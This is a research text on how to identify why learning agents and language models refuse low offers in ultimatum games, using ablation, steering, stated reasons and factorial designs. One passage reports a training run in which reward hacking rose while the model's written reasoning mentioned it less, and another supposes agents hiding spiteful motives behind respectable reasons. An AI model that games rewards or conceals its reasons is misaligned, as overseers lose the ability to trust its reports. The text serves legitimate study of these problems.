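Retraining an agent without a reward term and deleting the term after training can give opposite results. Suppose an agent's reward subtracts 30 cents for every dollar the proposer gets (a σ of 0.3), and the agent learns to refuse $2. A new agent rewarded only for its own dollars, in games where nobody hears about refusals, should learn to accept. But deleting the term from the trained agent's reward changes nothing, because the spite is already in its fixed weights and the reward no longer affects its choices.

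The discount factor, γ, sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one encounter later. In an endless series of encounters, it has the same role in the investment rule as the chance of another encounter. In the running example, refusing $2 is therefore the better choice for an agent that cares only about its own money if γ is above about 0.73. Such an agent should learn to refuse at a γ of 0.9 and accept at 0.6. The agent with a σ of 0.3 learns to refuse at both values, because refusing spares it an immediate loss of 40 cents. Changing γ works like changing the remaining horizon, except that the game stays the same and agents have no instructions about its length to misread.

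Training software also divides experience into episodes, and often ignores how an action in one episode affects later episodes. Splitting a series of encounters into separate episodes then removes the agent's reason to learn reputation-building, even if later proposers still hear about every refusal.

| Part removed | New agent trained without it | Finished agent that loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward term for others' payoffs | Learns no refusals from spite, inequity aversion or payback | Keeps refusing |
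| Most of the weight on later rewards | Learns no reputation-building refusals | Keeps refusing, unless it plans ahead using γ |
| Record of partners' past acts | Learns no revenge for earlier acts | Stops avenging earlier acts, but can still refuse a low offer |
| Link between episodes | Learns no refusals that pay off only in later episodes | Keeps refusing, unless it relied on notes from earlier episodes |

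A reputation-builder may refuse low offers while its record is clean and accept them once proposers have seen it give in. Hiding the record from the agent, but not from the proposers, could therefore change its refusals. It should not change a spiteful agent's refusals, because they don't depend on the record. Similarly, if an agent keeps its policy in written notes, erasing them removes its commitment, but a disposition in the weights remains.

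### Adding and removing reward terms

In an early experiment of this kind, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, 2018) trained groups of five agents on Harvest, a video game in which apples grow back only if players leave enough of them nearby. Any agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Agents rewarded only for their own points failed to harvest sustainably. When a single agent in the group also lost reward when it had earned less than the others (Fehr and Schmidt's α), it fined the agents that took too much, and the group's harvest became sustainable. The fines wasted much of what the group earned.

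The researchers also delivered the same penalty late, and its benefit disappeared. This is a good control because the delayed penalty changes the reward by the same amount but no longer coincides with the other agents' overharvesting. The benefit evidently depended on when the penalty arrived.

In a simpler two-player game, one agent had half as many apples as the other and could press a button to remove the apples that the richer player had not yet collected. Agents trained with the α term pressed the button even though doing so earned them nothing, while selfish agents did not press it.

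So the term is enough to teach an agent to harm someone who is ahead. A spite term would teach the same thing, and Hughes and colleagues could have separated the two by giving the button to the richer player, but did not. They also did not test what the trained agents depended on. The agents could see a running measure of everyone's recent rewards, so a researcher could scramble this measure after training. If an agent still fined the same players, it would be reacting to something else, such as the sight of a player in a depleted patch.

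### Punishment that pays for itself

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) added and removed several mechanisms in groups of five agents that played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. When an agent punished a defector, the punisher's public reputation rose by 2 and the defector lost 3 points. In some groups, agents could use these reputations to choose a partner at the start of each ten-round episode, while in others the software paired them at random.

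The researchers also varied what punishers earned. Under one rule, punishing a defector left the punisher 3 points worse off, and no group learned to punish, with or without partner selection. Under the other, a bonus left the punisher 2 points better off, so this was not costly punishment, and every group learned to cooperate. Punishment therefore depended on the bonus and not on partner selection, but an observer who saw only the second rule combined with partner selection might have concluded that the punishers were building reputations.

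Reputation may still be able to sustain costly punishment in such agents. Where agents punished their own partners, reputation affected only the choice of partner, so a punishment in round 1 could earn nothing back until the next episode, ten rounds later. These agents discounted future rewards with a γ of 0.9 per round, so a reward that far off counts for 35 percent of its value and would have to be worth about 8.6 points to make up for the loss of 3. If the software also leaves out effects on later episodes, the reward counts for nothing. Training on one long episode with several rounds of partner selection would be a fairer test.

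A more basic problem with counting punishments by learning agents is that some of them are random exploration, which has to be turned off before anyone infers a motive. In this experiment, the network that decided whether to punish acted at random at least a fifth of the time during training. With two options, that alone produces a punishment in about one decision in ten.

Recent ablations of reputation have measured cooperation rather than punishment. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes ten agents that learned to judge each other from their own dealings and from gossip. Cooperation fell significantly without gossip and never developed without judgments from direct dealings, because gossip then had no reliable basis. These results show what the agents needed while learning to cooperate, but not whether they still needed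 it afterward.

Shortening a memory is also different from removing it. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), one learning agent faced programmed opponents that responded to its reputation. The agent learned to cooperate nearly always, with a payoff between 4.26 and 4.36, whether its reputation covered its last act, its last three or all of them. A record of one act was enough to make cooperation worthwhile, so removing the incentive would have required removing the record entirely.

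### Refusals that training never corrected

An agent rewarded only for the money it earns may still refuse low offers because it rarely receives any, so training has few chances to correct the refusals.

*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) showed how this can happen in a simulated ultimatum game over 40 units. Each proposer had a fixed offer, each responder had a fixed minimum it would accept, and strategies with above-average earnings became more common. A small share of players adopted strategies at random, as if they had confused this game with another. The players did not look ahead, remember opponents or care about other players' payoffs.

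Standard theory predicts an offer of 1 unit. Starting from an even mix of strategies, proposers settled on offers of 7 when both sides made errors equally often, and 9 when responders made errors at least ten times as often as proposers. The offer fell to 1 when proposers made errors a hundred times as often as responders.

Hardly anyone refused an offer by the end. Almost nobody offered less than 9, so a responder with a minimum of 9 earned practically as much as one who would take anything. Learning therefore did very little to reduce high minimums, and random errors kept enough of them in the population to make low offers unprofitable. Responders might well make more errors than proposers, since they have little at stake when offers are tiny. When Gale and colleagues let error rates rise as the stakes fell, the offer settled at 9 under all sixteen settings they list.

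Gale and colleagues warn against reading much into the number 9, which depends on how the errors are distributed. In a version with only two possible offers, which they could solve exactly, willingness to refuse persists if responders are more than about 5.8 times as error-prone as proposers. The result also depends on when a simulation is stopped, because even in those that ended at an offer of 1, proposers first spent a while at 7 or 9. They note that the simple learners in *Learning in Games* (1995) also spent long periods near such outcomes.

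Suppose one proposer in a thousand offers an AI responder $2. Refusing that offer loses the responder an average of a fifth of a cent per game, and the mistake can be corrected in training only once in a thousand games. The resulting agent would refuse $2 in private, in the last round and when everyone knows its type. It would look spiteful or committed, although nothing in its reward favors refusal.

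This can also make a reward ablation misleading. A researcher might delete the spite term and continue training the same agent instead of starting again. If proposers have already learned not to offer the agent $2, it will keep refusing such offers because it gets too few of them to learn to accept, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the spite term never mattered. Adding scripted proposers who often offer $2 fixes this. Refusals that persisted only because training never corrected them should then disappear, provided the reward is only money and refusing earns nothing later.

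### Deleting sentences and renaming acts

With a language model, the easiest part to remove is a sentence of the prompt. The experimenter makes the same offer with and without the sentence and compares the refusal rates. Deleting a sentence about the situation, such as "Later proposers will see your answer", is a rough version of the test of observability. If the refusals stop when the experimenter deletes a description of the agent, such as "You never let anyone take advantage of you", the model was playing an assigned role, as the GPT-4o agents with personas may have been.

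Deleting a sentence from the prompt leaves its subject unspecified. For example, without the statement that later proposers will see its answer, the model may still respond as if they will. A better comparison replaces the statement with its opposite, as Jung and colleagues did with their public and private conditions. Swapping in an irrelevant sentence of the same length also helps, because Chen's prompt changes showed that small edits can have large effects.

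The word "punish" may itself influence a model, because it suggests that someone deserves to suffer and that the punisher is acting properly. The experimenter can test this by offering two options that each cost $2: one called "punish", which takes nothing from the other player, and one called "option K", which removes $8. A spiteful agent with a σ above 1/4 buys only option K, as does an agent seeking payback against a player who treated it badly. A model that buys only "punish" is responding to the word or expressing disapproval. Words such as "cheat" and "unfair" may have a similar influence, and the experimenter can replace them with a plain account of who took what.

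Deleting a word from a prompt can make the word seem less influential than it is. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, divide $100 in the dictator game. It gave away 49.1 percent on average when the prompt called it "a generous decision maker", 22.1 percent when the prompt called it selfish, and 46.4 percent when the prompt used neither word. Deleting "selfish" changed its giving by 24 percentage points, while deleting "generous" changed it by less than 3, because the model already gave almost half without the word. Deleting an instruction to be fair could likewise make the instruction seem irrelevant if the model refuses a $2 offer without it.

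### Changing internal activity

Zhang and colleagues then looked inside the model for the cause of the gap between the generous and selfish prompts. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to a recognizable idea. They picked out 2,048 features (0.024 percent of the total) whose activity differed consistently between the two prompts across nine wordings.

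To test whether these features influenced giving, the researchers kept the generous prompt but set chosen features to their values under the selfish prompt, a method called activation patching. The most influential were 328 features that tended to be more active on multi-step reasoning problems than on quick judgments. Patching them cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the prompts. For comparison, the researchers patched 328 features drawn at random from those they had not assigned to either kind of task, which cut giving by 0.6 points.

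The researchers also steered the model by combining 655 of the features into a single direction and adding it to the model's activity under a neutral prompt. In the trust game, an investor sends money that triples on the way and hopes to get some back. Generous steering raised the model's average investment from 16.4 to 43.2 percent of its money, while steering in the opposite, selfish direction reduced it to 2.8 percent. In the ultimatum game, generous steering raised the lowest offer that the model would accept as responder, and selfish steering lowered it.

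The responder result is odd if the direction represents altruism, because an altruist should accept a low offer rather than leave the proposer with nothing. A preference for equal splits fits the result better, and some of the features promote words such as "split" and "equal". The selfish direction doesn't seem to represent spite either, since a spiteful responder would demand more.

In every one of these games, the generous or fair answer was a larger number, so another possibility is that the direction simply pushes answers toward 50 and away from 0. Zhang and colleagues tested the direction on three numerical puzzles and found negligible changes, but a small push is unlikely to change the answer to a puzzle with only one correct answer. Asking the model how much it would keep would be a better test, because the generous answer would then be a smaller number.

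*Sparks of Rationality* reports a more direct attempt to change refusals. The responders, chiefly the reasoning model Qwen3-4B, received every whole-dollar offer below half the total, for totals from $5 to $15. The researchers induced sadness or disgust either by telling the model to pretend to feel it or by adding an emotion direction, derived from labeled examples of emotional text, to the activity in two of its layers. Both emotions increased refusals in Qwen3-4B and most of the other models, though the instruction-tuned Olmo3-7B was a notable exception. The paper charts these increases as Hedges' g, a difference in means divided by the standard deviation, so they aren't directly comparable with the percentage points in the altruism study.

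Sadness also made Qwen3-4B give more in the dictator game. Spite would have made it give less, so sadness probably didn't increase refusals by making the model spiteful. Prompting and steering also support different conclusions, since a model told to act sad may be imitating sad people when it refuses. In a gambling task, even an instruction to feel mild fear stopped Qwen3-4B from gambling at all, while steering had more graded effects.

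### Why steering is not removal

Steering shows that a feature can change a choice, but not that it normally does. Let h be the vector of the model's internal activations at some point, and let v be a unit vector in the feature's direction. Steering adds a chosen multiple β of v, giving h + βv. Ablation subtracts the component of h along v, giving h − (h·v)v.

Suppose v represents hostility, and h·v is only 0.1 when the model refuses $2 without any intervention. Steering with a β of 30 might make it refuse nearly everything. Ablating v changes h·v by only 0.1 and probably leaves the refusal unchanged. Hostility could then be capable of causing refusals without having caused this one.

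Neither study removed its features during ordinary, unsteered refusals. For sadness, researchers could subtract the sadness direction from an unsteered model and see whether it still refuses. Setting the feature to its average level may be safer than setting it to zero, since zero can be an unusual value that disrupts the rest of the network.

### Damage, backups and controls

An ablation can stop refusals by breaking something unrelated to motive, and strong steering can do similar damage. In one example in *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-8B under strong fear steering lost track of whether it was supposed to pick the better or the worse option. Strong steering also made Qwen3-4B's gambles less sensitive to the expected payoff. A responder too damaged to process an offer might accept everything, which would look like a loss of spite. To check for this, the experimenter can offer it $2 when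 refusing pays $4. A responder that still understands the game and favors higher payoffs should refuse.

The control ablation should disturb the model as much as the real one. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of features, but features that are seldom active barely change when patched. Their random set came from a pool that included features too rarely active to classify, so it may have disturbed the model less. A stricter control would also match the total change in activity.

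Removing a feature that influences behavior can have little effect if another feature can produce the same behavior, just as a second sufficient motive can hide the first. Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of $2 offers. Removing its hostility features lowers the rate to 76 percent, removing its fairness features lowers it to 75 percent, and removing both lowers it to 12 percent. Removing random features, matched in size to the two sets combined, leaves it at 78 percent. Either set of features can therefore sustain most of the refusals without the other.

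Retraining makes backups even more likely, because the new agent can learn to do the same thing for a different reason. If a researcher removes the spite term in a setting where refusals also bring better offers, the new agent may refuse as often as the old one, but to build a reputation. Refusal rates in that setting wouldn't reveal the change, but the researcher could detect it by offering both agents $2 in private, as long as each has also trained on private games.

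## What agents' stated reasons can show

A language model that refuses a $2 offer will usually explain why if asked, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading these statements is much easier than retraining the agent or searching its internal activity. But an agent can give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

### Reasoning, explanations and questionnaires

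Reasoning written before a choice can influence it, because a language model produces each word from the text so far, including its own reasoning. If an agent calculates that refusing will bring $3 in better offers and then refuses, the calculation may have led to the refusal, or the choice may have been fixed before the model wrote anything. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep reasoning long after their answer is fixed.

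An explanation written after a choice can't have caused it. The model generates a reason from a transcript that ends in a refusal, much as an outside reader could. The explanation is still useful if the model has information about its own tendencies that the reader doesn't.

Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask an agent about its motives in general, such as how much it cares about equal outcomes. Fixed scales make agents easy to compare, and the answers show how a model describes itself or its assigned persona. But the questions also suggest the motives, so an agent that never considered deterrence can still rate its importance at 7 out of 10.

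Statements made before a choice can predict it very well. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Where agents broke their announcements most often, more than 90 percent of the breaches had appeared in their private plans. But in a game where one player must volunteer to accept a lower payoff for everyone's benefit, only 4.5 percent of GPT-5.2's breaches had appeared in its plans. Shi and colleagues treat the plans as self-reports, not verified intentions.

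An agent's plan can also predict what it will do without revealing why. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama-4-Maverick agents broke 98 percent of their announcements. They announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, which left all five players better off than if everyone had ordered expensive meals. GPT-5.2 agents broke almost as many announcements but ordered the expensive meals. An observer who knew only that both kinds of agent planned to break their word might have thought both were cheating.

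### What "unfair" could mean

An agent might write "I refuse because this is unfair" for several reasons. An inequity-averse responder could be objecting to the $6 gap, and one seeking payback could be objecting to the proposer's choice to offer so little. A reputation-builder might write it to become known for insisting on fairness, especially if later proposers will read it. A model might also write it because people in its training text write such things, regardless of why it refused.

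People can also apply a familiar standard where it makes little sense. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) ran a public goods game in which contributing reduced the contributor's and the group's earnings. Most participants in a follow-up experiment still judged it inappropriate not to contribute. A player who fined someone for not contributing could sincerely call that choice unfair.

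When an agent rejects an offer as "unfair", it isn't clear what would change its mind. It should accept the same offer generated at random if it objects to the proposer's choice, or accept with a bonus that closes the gap in payoffs if it objects to the gap. A more specific reason, such as "later proposers will see this", is no more likely to be true, but an experimenter can test it more easily. If that is the agent's reason, it should accept when later proposers won't see its response, unless it has another sufficient reason to refuse.

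An experimenter can ask the agent to be more specific, for instance about what change to the offer or the rules would make it accept. The answer is still only the agent's prediction of its own behavior, and the experimenter has to make the change to check it.

### Emotion ratings and punishment in *Outraged AI*

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the emotions that language models report are connected to costly punishment. In each trial, one player divided 30 points with another and kept between 15 and 20. For a price of 0 to 9 points, an observer with 10 points could reduce the first player's earnings to zero without changing the second player's share. Six divisions and ten prices made 60 trials, each with a new anonymous pair, so punishing couldn't build a reputation.

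Each observer rated how pleasant and how intense their emotions were, on scales from −100 to 100, after seeing the division and again after choosing. The observers were 1,017 people and 4,068 agents, with the agents split equally among GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all of which are now old. Each agent's persona copied one person's age, gender and questionnaire scores, including scores for sensitivity to injustice and emotional reactivity.

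All four models punished more often than people did. Their punishment jumped when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high, whereas people punished more as the division became more unequal. The price of punishing also affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when the price was higher. For people and every model except GPT-3.5, the reported change in feeling was more positive after punishing than after accepting the division.

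The table's first column shows how strongly the pleasantness rating given before the choice correlated with punishing an unequal division, with the price held constant. The second column shows how much the odds of punishing rose when agents had to give ratings, compared with when they didn't. It converts the paper's regression estimates into odds.

| | Correlation of pleasantness with punishment | Asking for ratings multiplied the odds of punishing by about |
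|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | 2 |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | 170 |

The ratings clearly predict choices in three of the models, but this doesn't show that emotion drove the choices. The agents rated their emotions after seeing the division, so a model that classifies a 16–14 split as unfair might report displeasure and punish because of that classification, with neither response causing the other.

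Liu and colleagues varied whether agents had to report an emotion, but not which emotion they had, so their experiment supports a narrower conclusion than they draw. They take the second column as causal evidence that models use emotion to guide decisions, and argue that it rules out an association merely inherited from training text. But after writing −70 for pleasantness, a model may punish because such a text usually continues that way, and training text would teach that association. Asking for an emotion also suggests that feelings ought to matter to the decision.

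The pattern across models is another reason for doubt. Asking for ratings increased punishment more in models whose ratings correlated less with their punishment. One would expect the opposite if the request had brought out an emotion that was already guiding the choice. The comparison is rough, though, because the punishment of a model that punishes almost every unequal division varies little, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

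Liu and colleagues also checked whether any extra task would have the same effect on people. They had 66 participants solve simple sums and mark the answers on a grid like the one used for emotions. Doing sums did not change how often people punished, and people who rated their emotions punished more than those who did sums. Liu and colleagues report this control only for people, so asking the models for any two numbers might also have increased their punishment.

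Two further versions of the experiment would help to show whether ratings predict choices, whether they cause them, and whether asking for a rating changes the choice. In one, some copies of a model would rate the division and other copies would choose without giving ratings. If the first group's ratings predicted the second group's choices, the ratings would reflect something that influences choices even when nobody asks about emotions. In the other, the experimenter would replace the agent's rating with an invented one, −70 for some agents and 0 for others, after the same division. If agents given −70 punished more often than agents given 0, the written rating would be influencing the choice, whatever state the model was in before.

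The choices in this experiment reveal more about motive than the ratings do. A spiteful observer with a σ of 0.3 would pay up to 4.5 points to destroy 15 and up to 4.8 to destroy 16, so it would punish at the same five prices (0 to 4) after either split. An observer that disliked being behind would have almost as much reason to punish after an even split, when it trails the first player by 5 points, as after a 16–14 split, when it trails by 6. One that wanted the two players to be equal wouldn't punish a 16–14 split at all, because punishing would turn a gap of 2 into a gap of 14. The jump in punishment between the even split and the 16–14 split fits a rule against dividing unequally, which the models may have learned as a norm or applied as a grievance on the second player's behalf.

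### Whether written reasons reflect the causes of a choice

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints to the answer in questions and examined the reasoning when a hint had influenced a model. The rate at which the reasoning mentioned the hint was often below 20 percent. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, cite this result among the main evidence against taking written reasoning at face value.

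Leaving out a cause is different from giving a false one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combine, so an explanation that omits an influential hint is unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a more charitable view, that a model may omit an influential cue because it had a limited budget for reasoning. If a responder refuses $2 and mentions only the gap between the players' shares, its reason is false if only its reputation mattered. If both mattered, the reason is true but incomplete, and closing the gap may not be enough to make it accept.

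A model's stated reasons can be incomplete even when researchers can look inside it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* that internal concepts that influenced a model's answer did not always appear in its written reasoning.

Explanations can still be informative on average. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to answer questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Five predictor models then guessed each model's answer to a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. The explanation's gain is the percentage by which it reduces the predictors' error rate. For example, raising accuracy from 70 to 79 percent cuts the error rate from 30 to 21 percent, a gain of 30 percent. The gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, depending on the model.

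Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve. That principle implies continuing in both versions, so it can't fully explain the pair of choices.

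But each model answered each question only once, so chance could account for some of these reversals. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that identical inputs can produce different answers and different explanations, and that a single run is not definitive evidence of faithfulness. An experimenter should run each version many times and compare the rates.

Researchers disagree about whether models have special insight into their own choices. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped the predictors more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. They attribute this to self-knowledge. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own and each other's behavior. Each model predicted the other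 as well as the other predicted itself, so the researchers found no sign of special insight.

Both results could be right. A model that treats cholesterol as important may cite it in an explanation and act on it in a similar case without using introspection to produce either answer. Its explanation would then reveal a stable belief that another model lacks. The models also differed, since Karvonen and colleagues ran this test only on models with 8 billion parameters.

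People's explanations have similar limits. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often infer the reasons for their choices from what seems plausible, as an outsider would. In one of their studies, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

Even so, people have some insight into why they punish. Claessens and colleagues asked 2,010 people about their reasons after they had played six games that distinguished different patterns of punishment. Those who said they wanted equal outcomes or wanted to enforce norms were more likely to have punished in ways that fit those reasons. Those who said they wanted to deter others were not clearly more likely to have followed the deterrent pattern. This is only weak evidence that people don't recognize deterrence as a motive,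 because just 15 participants followed that pattern exactly and nobody could be deterred in games played only once.

Another answer on the questionnaire looks like an admission of spite but may reflect only carelessness. People who reported punishing those who had done no harm were more likely to have chosen at random, and they also tended to report choosing at random.

### When an agent needs its reasoning

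The case for trusting written reasoning is strongest when a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, because the text then contains at least part of the computation.

Jia and Mu tested how much a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They took questions that small open-weight models had answered correctly, altered one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the altered step led to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time on grade-school math, 22.3 percent on knowledge questions and 40.9 percent on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The kind of alteration differed between these sets, but errors were also more common on harder questions when the kind of alteration was the same. Changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5 percent of the time on hard multi-step arithmetic, 16 times as often as on grade-school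 math.

On easy problems, the model mostly reached the right answer whatever its reasoning contained. As Jia and Mu point out, the test shows how much the reasoning text affects the answer, not whether the text describes the model's internal computation. Another of their models, which had learned from a reasoning model, followed altered steps much less often, so the pattern may be weaker in models that check their own work.

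Refusing a $2 offer requires no calculation, so an agent's written reasoning may have little effect on its decision. An experimenter can make the decision harder by requiring a calculation. Suppose seven proposers are still to come, each has a 40 percent chance of hearing about a refusal, and those who hear will offer 75 cents more on average. Refusing then brings an expected $2.10, slightly more than the $2 it costs. With six proposers to come, it brings only $1.80. If an agent gets such cases right only when it can write out its reasoning, its decisions probably depend on the calculation.

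The experimenter can then change the $2.10 in the agent's reasoning to $1.10 and let the agent continue. If the agent now accepts, the calculated return was influencing its choice, as reputation-building predicts. If it notices the error and recalculates, the experimenter learns little about its motive and has to change the actual number of proposers instead. A purely spiteful agent would refuse in every version.

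This approach is much better at detecting reputation-building than spite. Harming a proposer for its own sake takes no calculation, so an agent could do it without writing about it. Reasoning that never mentions the proposer's losses is therefore weak evidence that the agent didn't want to cause them.

### Reasons that training hides and reasons that explain too little

Training can change what a model discloses without improving what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its production models, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, signs of reward hacking (taking shortcuts to score well) rose by 26 percent in the model's solutions, while related terms in its reasoning fell by 61 percent, according to a passage quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The share of hacks the model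 didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

If a developer penalized an agent for writing that it wanted to hurt a rival, the agent might refuse as often as before but give more respectable reasons.

An agent's stated reasons can also be accurate without explaining the overall pattern. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had language models set prices for competing firms, then compared the factors each model cited in its reasoning with the factors statistically related to its prices. GPT-5's reasoning matched its pricing more closely than any other model's did, yet its prices stayed above the competitive level. Each model had only a few runs and the results varied widely, but they show that checking each agent's reasoning isn't enough to explain what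 a group of agents does.

The same could happen with refusals. Suppose each responder accurately reports that it refuses $2 because the previous responder did. Proposers would learn to offer $5, as they would if the responders were building reputations, even though no responder was trying to raise later offers. The stated reasons would explain every refusal, but to explain why the low offers stopped, an experimenter would have to trace how each refusal affected later proposers and responders.

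### Testing a stated reason

A stated reason is most useful as a hypothesis to test. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes a test in which researchers change the factor identified as decisive in the model's reasoning and check whether its behavior changes as that reasoning implies. If an agent writes that it refuses $2 because later proposers will see its answer, the experimenter hides the answer from them and repeats the offer.

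Karvonen and colleagues automated a similar procedure. An investigating model examined unexpected behavior in another model, proposed causes, and ran 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt and sampling new responses each time. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30, so the original names had evidently misled the model. Each investigation cost one or two dollars, so testing an agent's reasons need not cost much more than collecting them.

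Editing an agent's reasoning tests something different from editing its situation. Deleting "later proposers will see this" from the reasoning tests whether that sentence affects the agent's answer, while hiding the refusal from later proposers tests whether observability does. If the agent responds to the audience even without writing about it, its answer could change only in the second test.

Experimenters can also test whether stated reasons distinguish agents that are building reputations from those that aren't. Suppose two groups of agents each refuse $2 offers in 80 percent of public games. The first group usually cites the effect on later proposers, and the second usually cites unfairness. If hiding refusals reduces the first group's rate to 20 percent and the second group's only to 70 percent, the reasons help identify which agents are building reputations. If both rates fall to 45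 percent, being observed affects both groups, but their stated reasons don't show which agents it affects most.

The experimenter should also test for motives that no agent mentions. Agents may have learned not to write about wanting to hurt a proposer, so even if every agent cites unfairness, the tests should include a condition in which the proposer keeps its $8 after a refusal.

An agent may give different reasons in different conditions but make the same choice. For example, it might say it refuses offers to influence later proposers when its refusals are public, and cite unfairness when they are private, yet refuse about 90 percent of the time in both conditions. Either motive may be enough to make it refuse, or it may refuse out of habit and give whichever reason suits the prompt. To find out, the experimenter can remove both reasons at once by keeping refusals private, letting a lottery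 set the offer and adding a bonus that closes the gap between the players' payoffs. If the agent still refuses about 90 percent of the time, neither reason explains its refusals.

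## A combined experiment, worked through with numbers

Refusing $2 can build an agent's reputation only if later proposers learn of the refusal, the agent will meet some of them, and they can tell that this agent was the one who refused. An experiment that varies one of these conditions at a time can miss that all three are needed together. Seyedin and colleagues varied how visible punishments were and whether agents knew which models they were playing with, but in separate experiments, so their results can't show whether visibility matters more when agents know each other's identities. Finding out requires testing every combination of the conditions.

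### Eight versions of one offer

In every version, a proposer offers the agent $2 of $10 in its first encounter, and three other proposers play afterward. The agent's refusal is either public, meaning those three see it, or private. The agent then plays with either all three of them or none, in which case they play with other responders. It either keeps its name or gets a new alias. The agent is told how the later proposers choose their offers. They normally offer $2, but if the responder they face has a refusal on record under its current name, they offer $5 with probability 0.25. Telling agents this rule prevents differences in their guesses about proposers from being mistaken for differences in motive.

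The table shows how much a refusal can be expected to add to the agent's later offers.

| | Three encounters left | None left |
|---|---|---|
| Public, keeps its name | $2.25 | $0 |
| Public, fresh alias | $0 | $0 |
| Private, keeps its name | $0 | $0 |
| Private, fresh alias | $0 | $0 |

Refusing costs $2, so it yields a net gain in only one of the eight cells, and that gain is 25 cents. The experimenter could widen the margin by raising the probability to 0.5, which would make the refusal worth $4.50. But an agent would then have reason to refuse in private too if it put the chance of a leak above 44 percent, rather than above 89 percent under the original rule.

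Each cell should get the same number of runs. *Optimizing Self-Monitoring in a Digital Weight Loss Intervention (Spark)*, the protocol for a medical trial with the same three-factor structure, explains that equal groups keep the tests of separate effects and interactions uncorrelated.

The three-way interaction measures how far the effect of one factor depends on the other two together. For a named agent, the first difference is the effect of making the refusal public with three encounters left, minus the same effect with none left. The interaction is that difference minus the corresponding difference for an agent with a fresh alias. A pure reputation-builder that never makes mistakes refuses 100 percent of the time when it is named, its refusal is public and three encounters are left, and never refuses otherwise, so its interaction is (100 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 100 percentage points.

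Across all eight cells, making the refusal public raises this agent's average refusal rate from 0 to 25 percent, and so does adding encounters or letting it keep its name. A report that gave only these averages would suggest three modest, separate effects, although no factor has any effect without the other two. By contrast, an agent that refuses whenever a prompt mentions an audience would refuse in all four public cells, showing a large effect of observation and no interaction.

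### Side tests and invented results

Each side test starts from the cell with a private refusal, no encounters left and a fresh alias, and makes one change described earlier. To test for spite, the agent is given $12 and can pay $2 to destroy an innocent player's $8. To test for negative reciprocity, a computer draws the $2 offer in place of the proposer. To test for commitment, the agent can show proposers the minimum it will accept before they make their offers, though a few offer $2 regardless.

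All the percentages below are invented. The pure cases assume that agents make the wrong choice 5 percent of the time. The money-burning column shows how often they pay to destroy the $8, and the other columns show how often they refuse the $2.

| Invented case | Public, named, three left | Each of the other three public cells | Each of the four private cells | Money-burning | Computer-made offer | Visible policy |
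|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation-building | 95 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Spite (σ = 0.3) | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Inequity aversion (α = 0.4) | 95 | 95 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 95 |
| Negative reciprocity (ρ = 0.3) | 95 | 95 | 95 | 5 | 5 | 95 |
| Commitment, only where proposers see it | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 95 |
| Mixed | 65 | 52 | 49 | 6 | 29 | 51 |

An agent with a fixed rule against low offers would produce the same row as an inequity-averse one. The $6 bonus described earlier would distinguish the two, because only the rule-follower would still refuse.

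In the mixed case, making a named agent's refusal public raises the rate by 65 − 49 = 16 points with three encounters left and by 52 − 49 = 3 points with none, a difference of 13 points. With a fresh alias, the effect is 3 points at either horizon, so the difference is 0. The three-way interaction is therefore 13 − 0 = 13 points.

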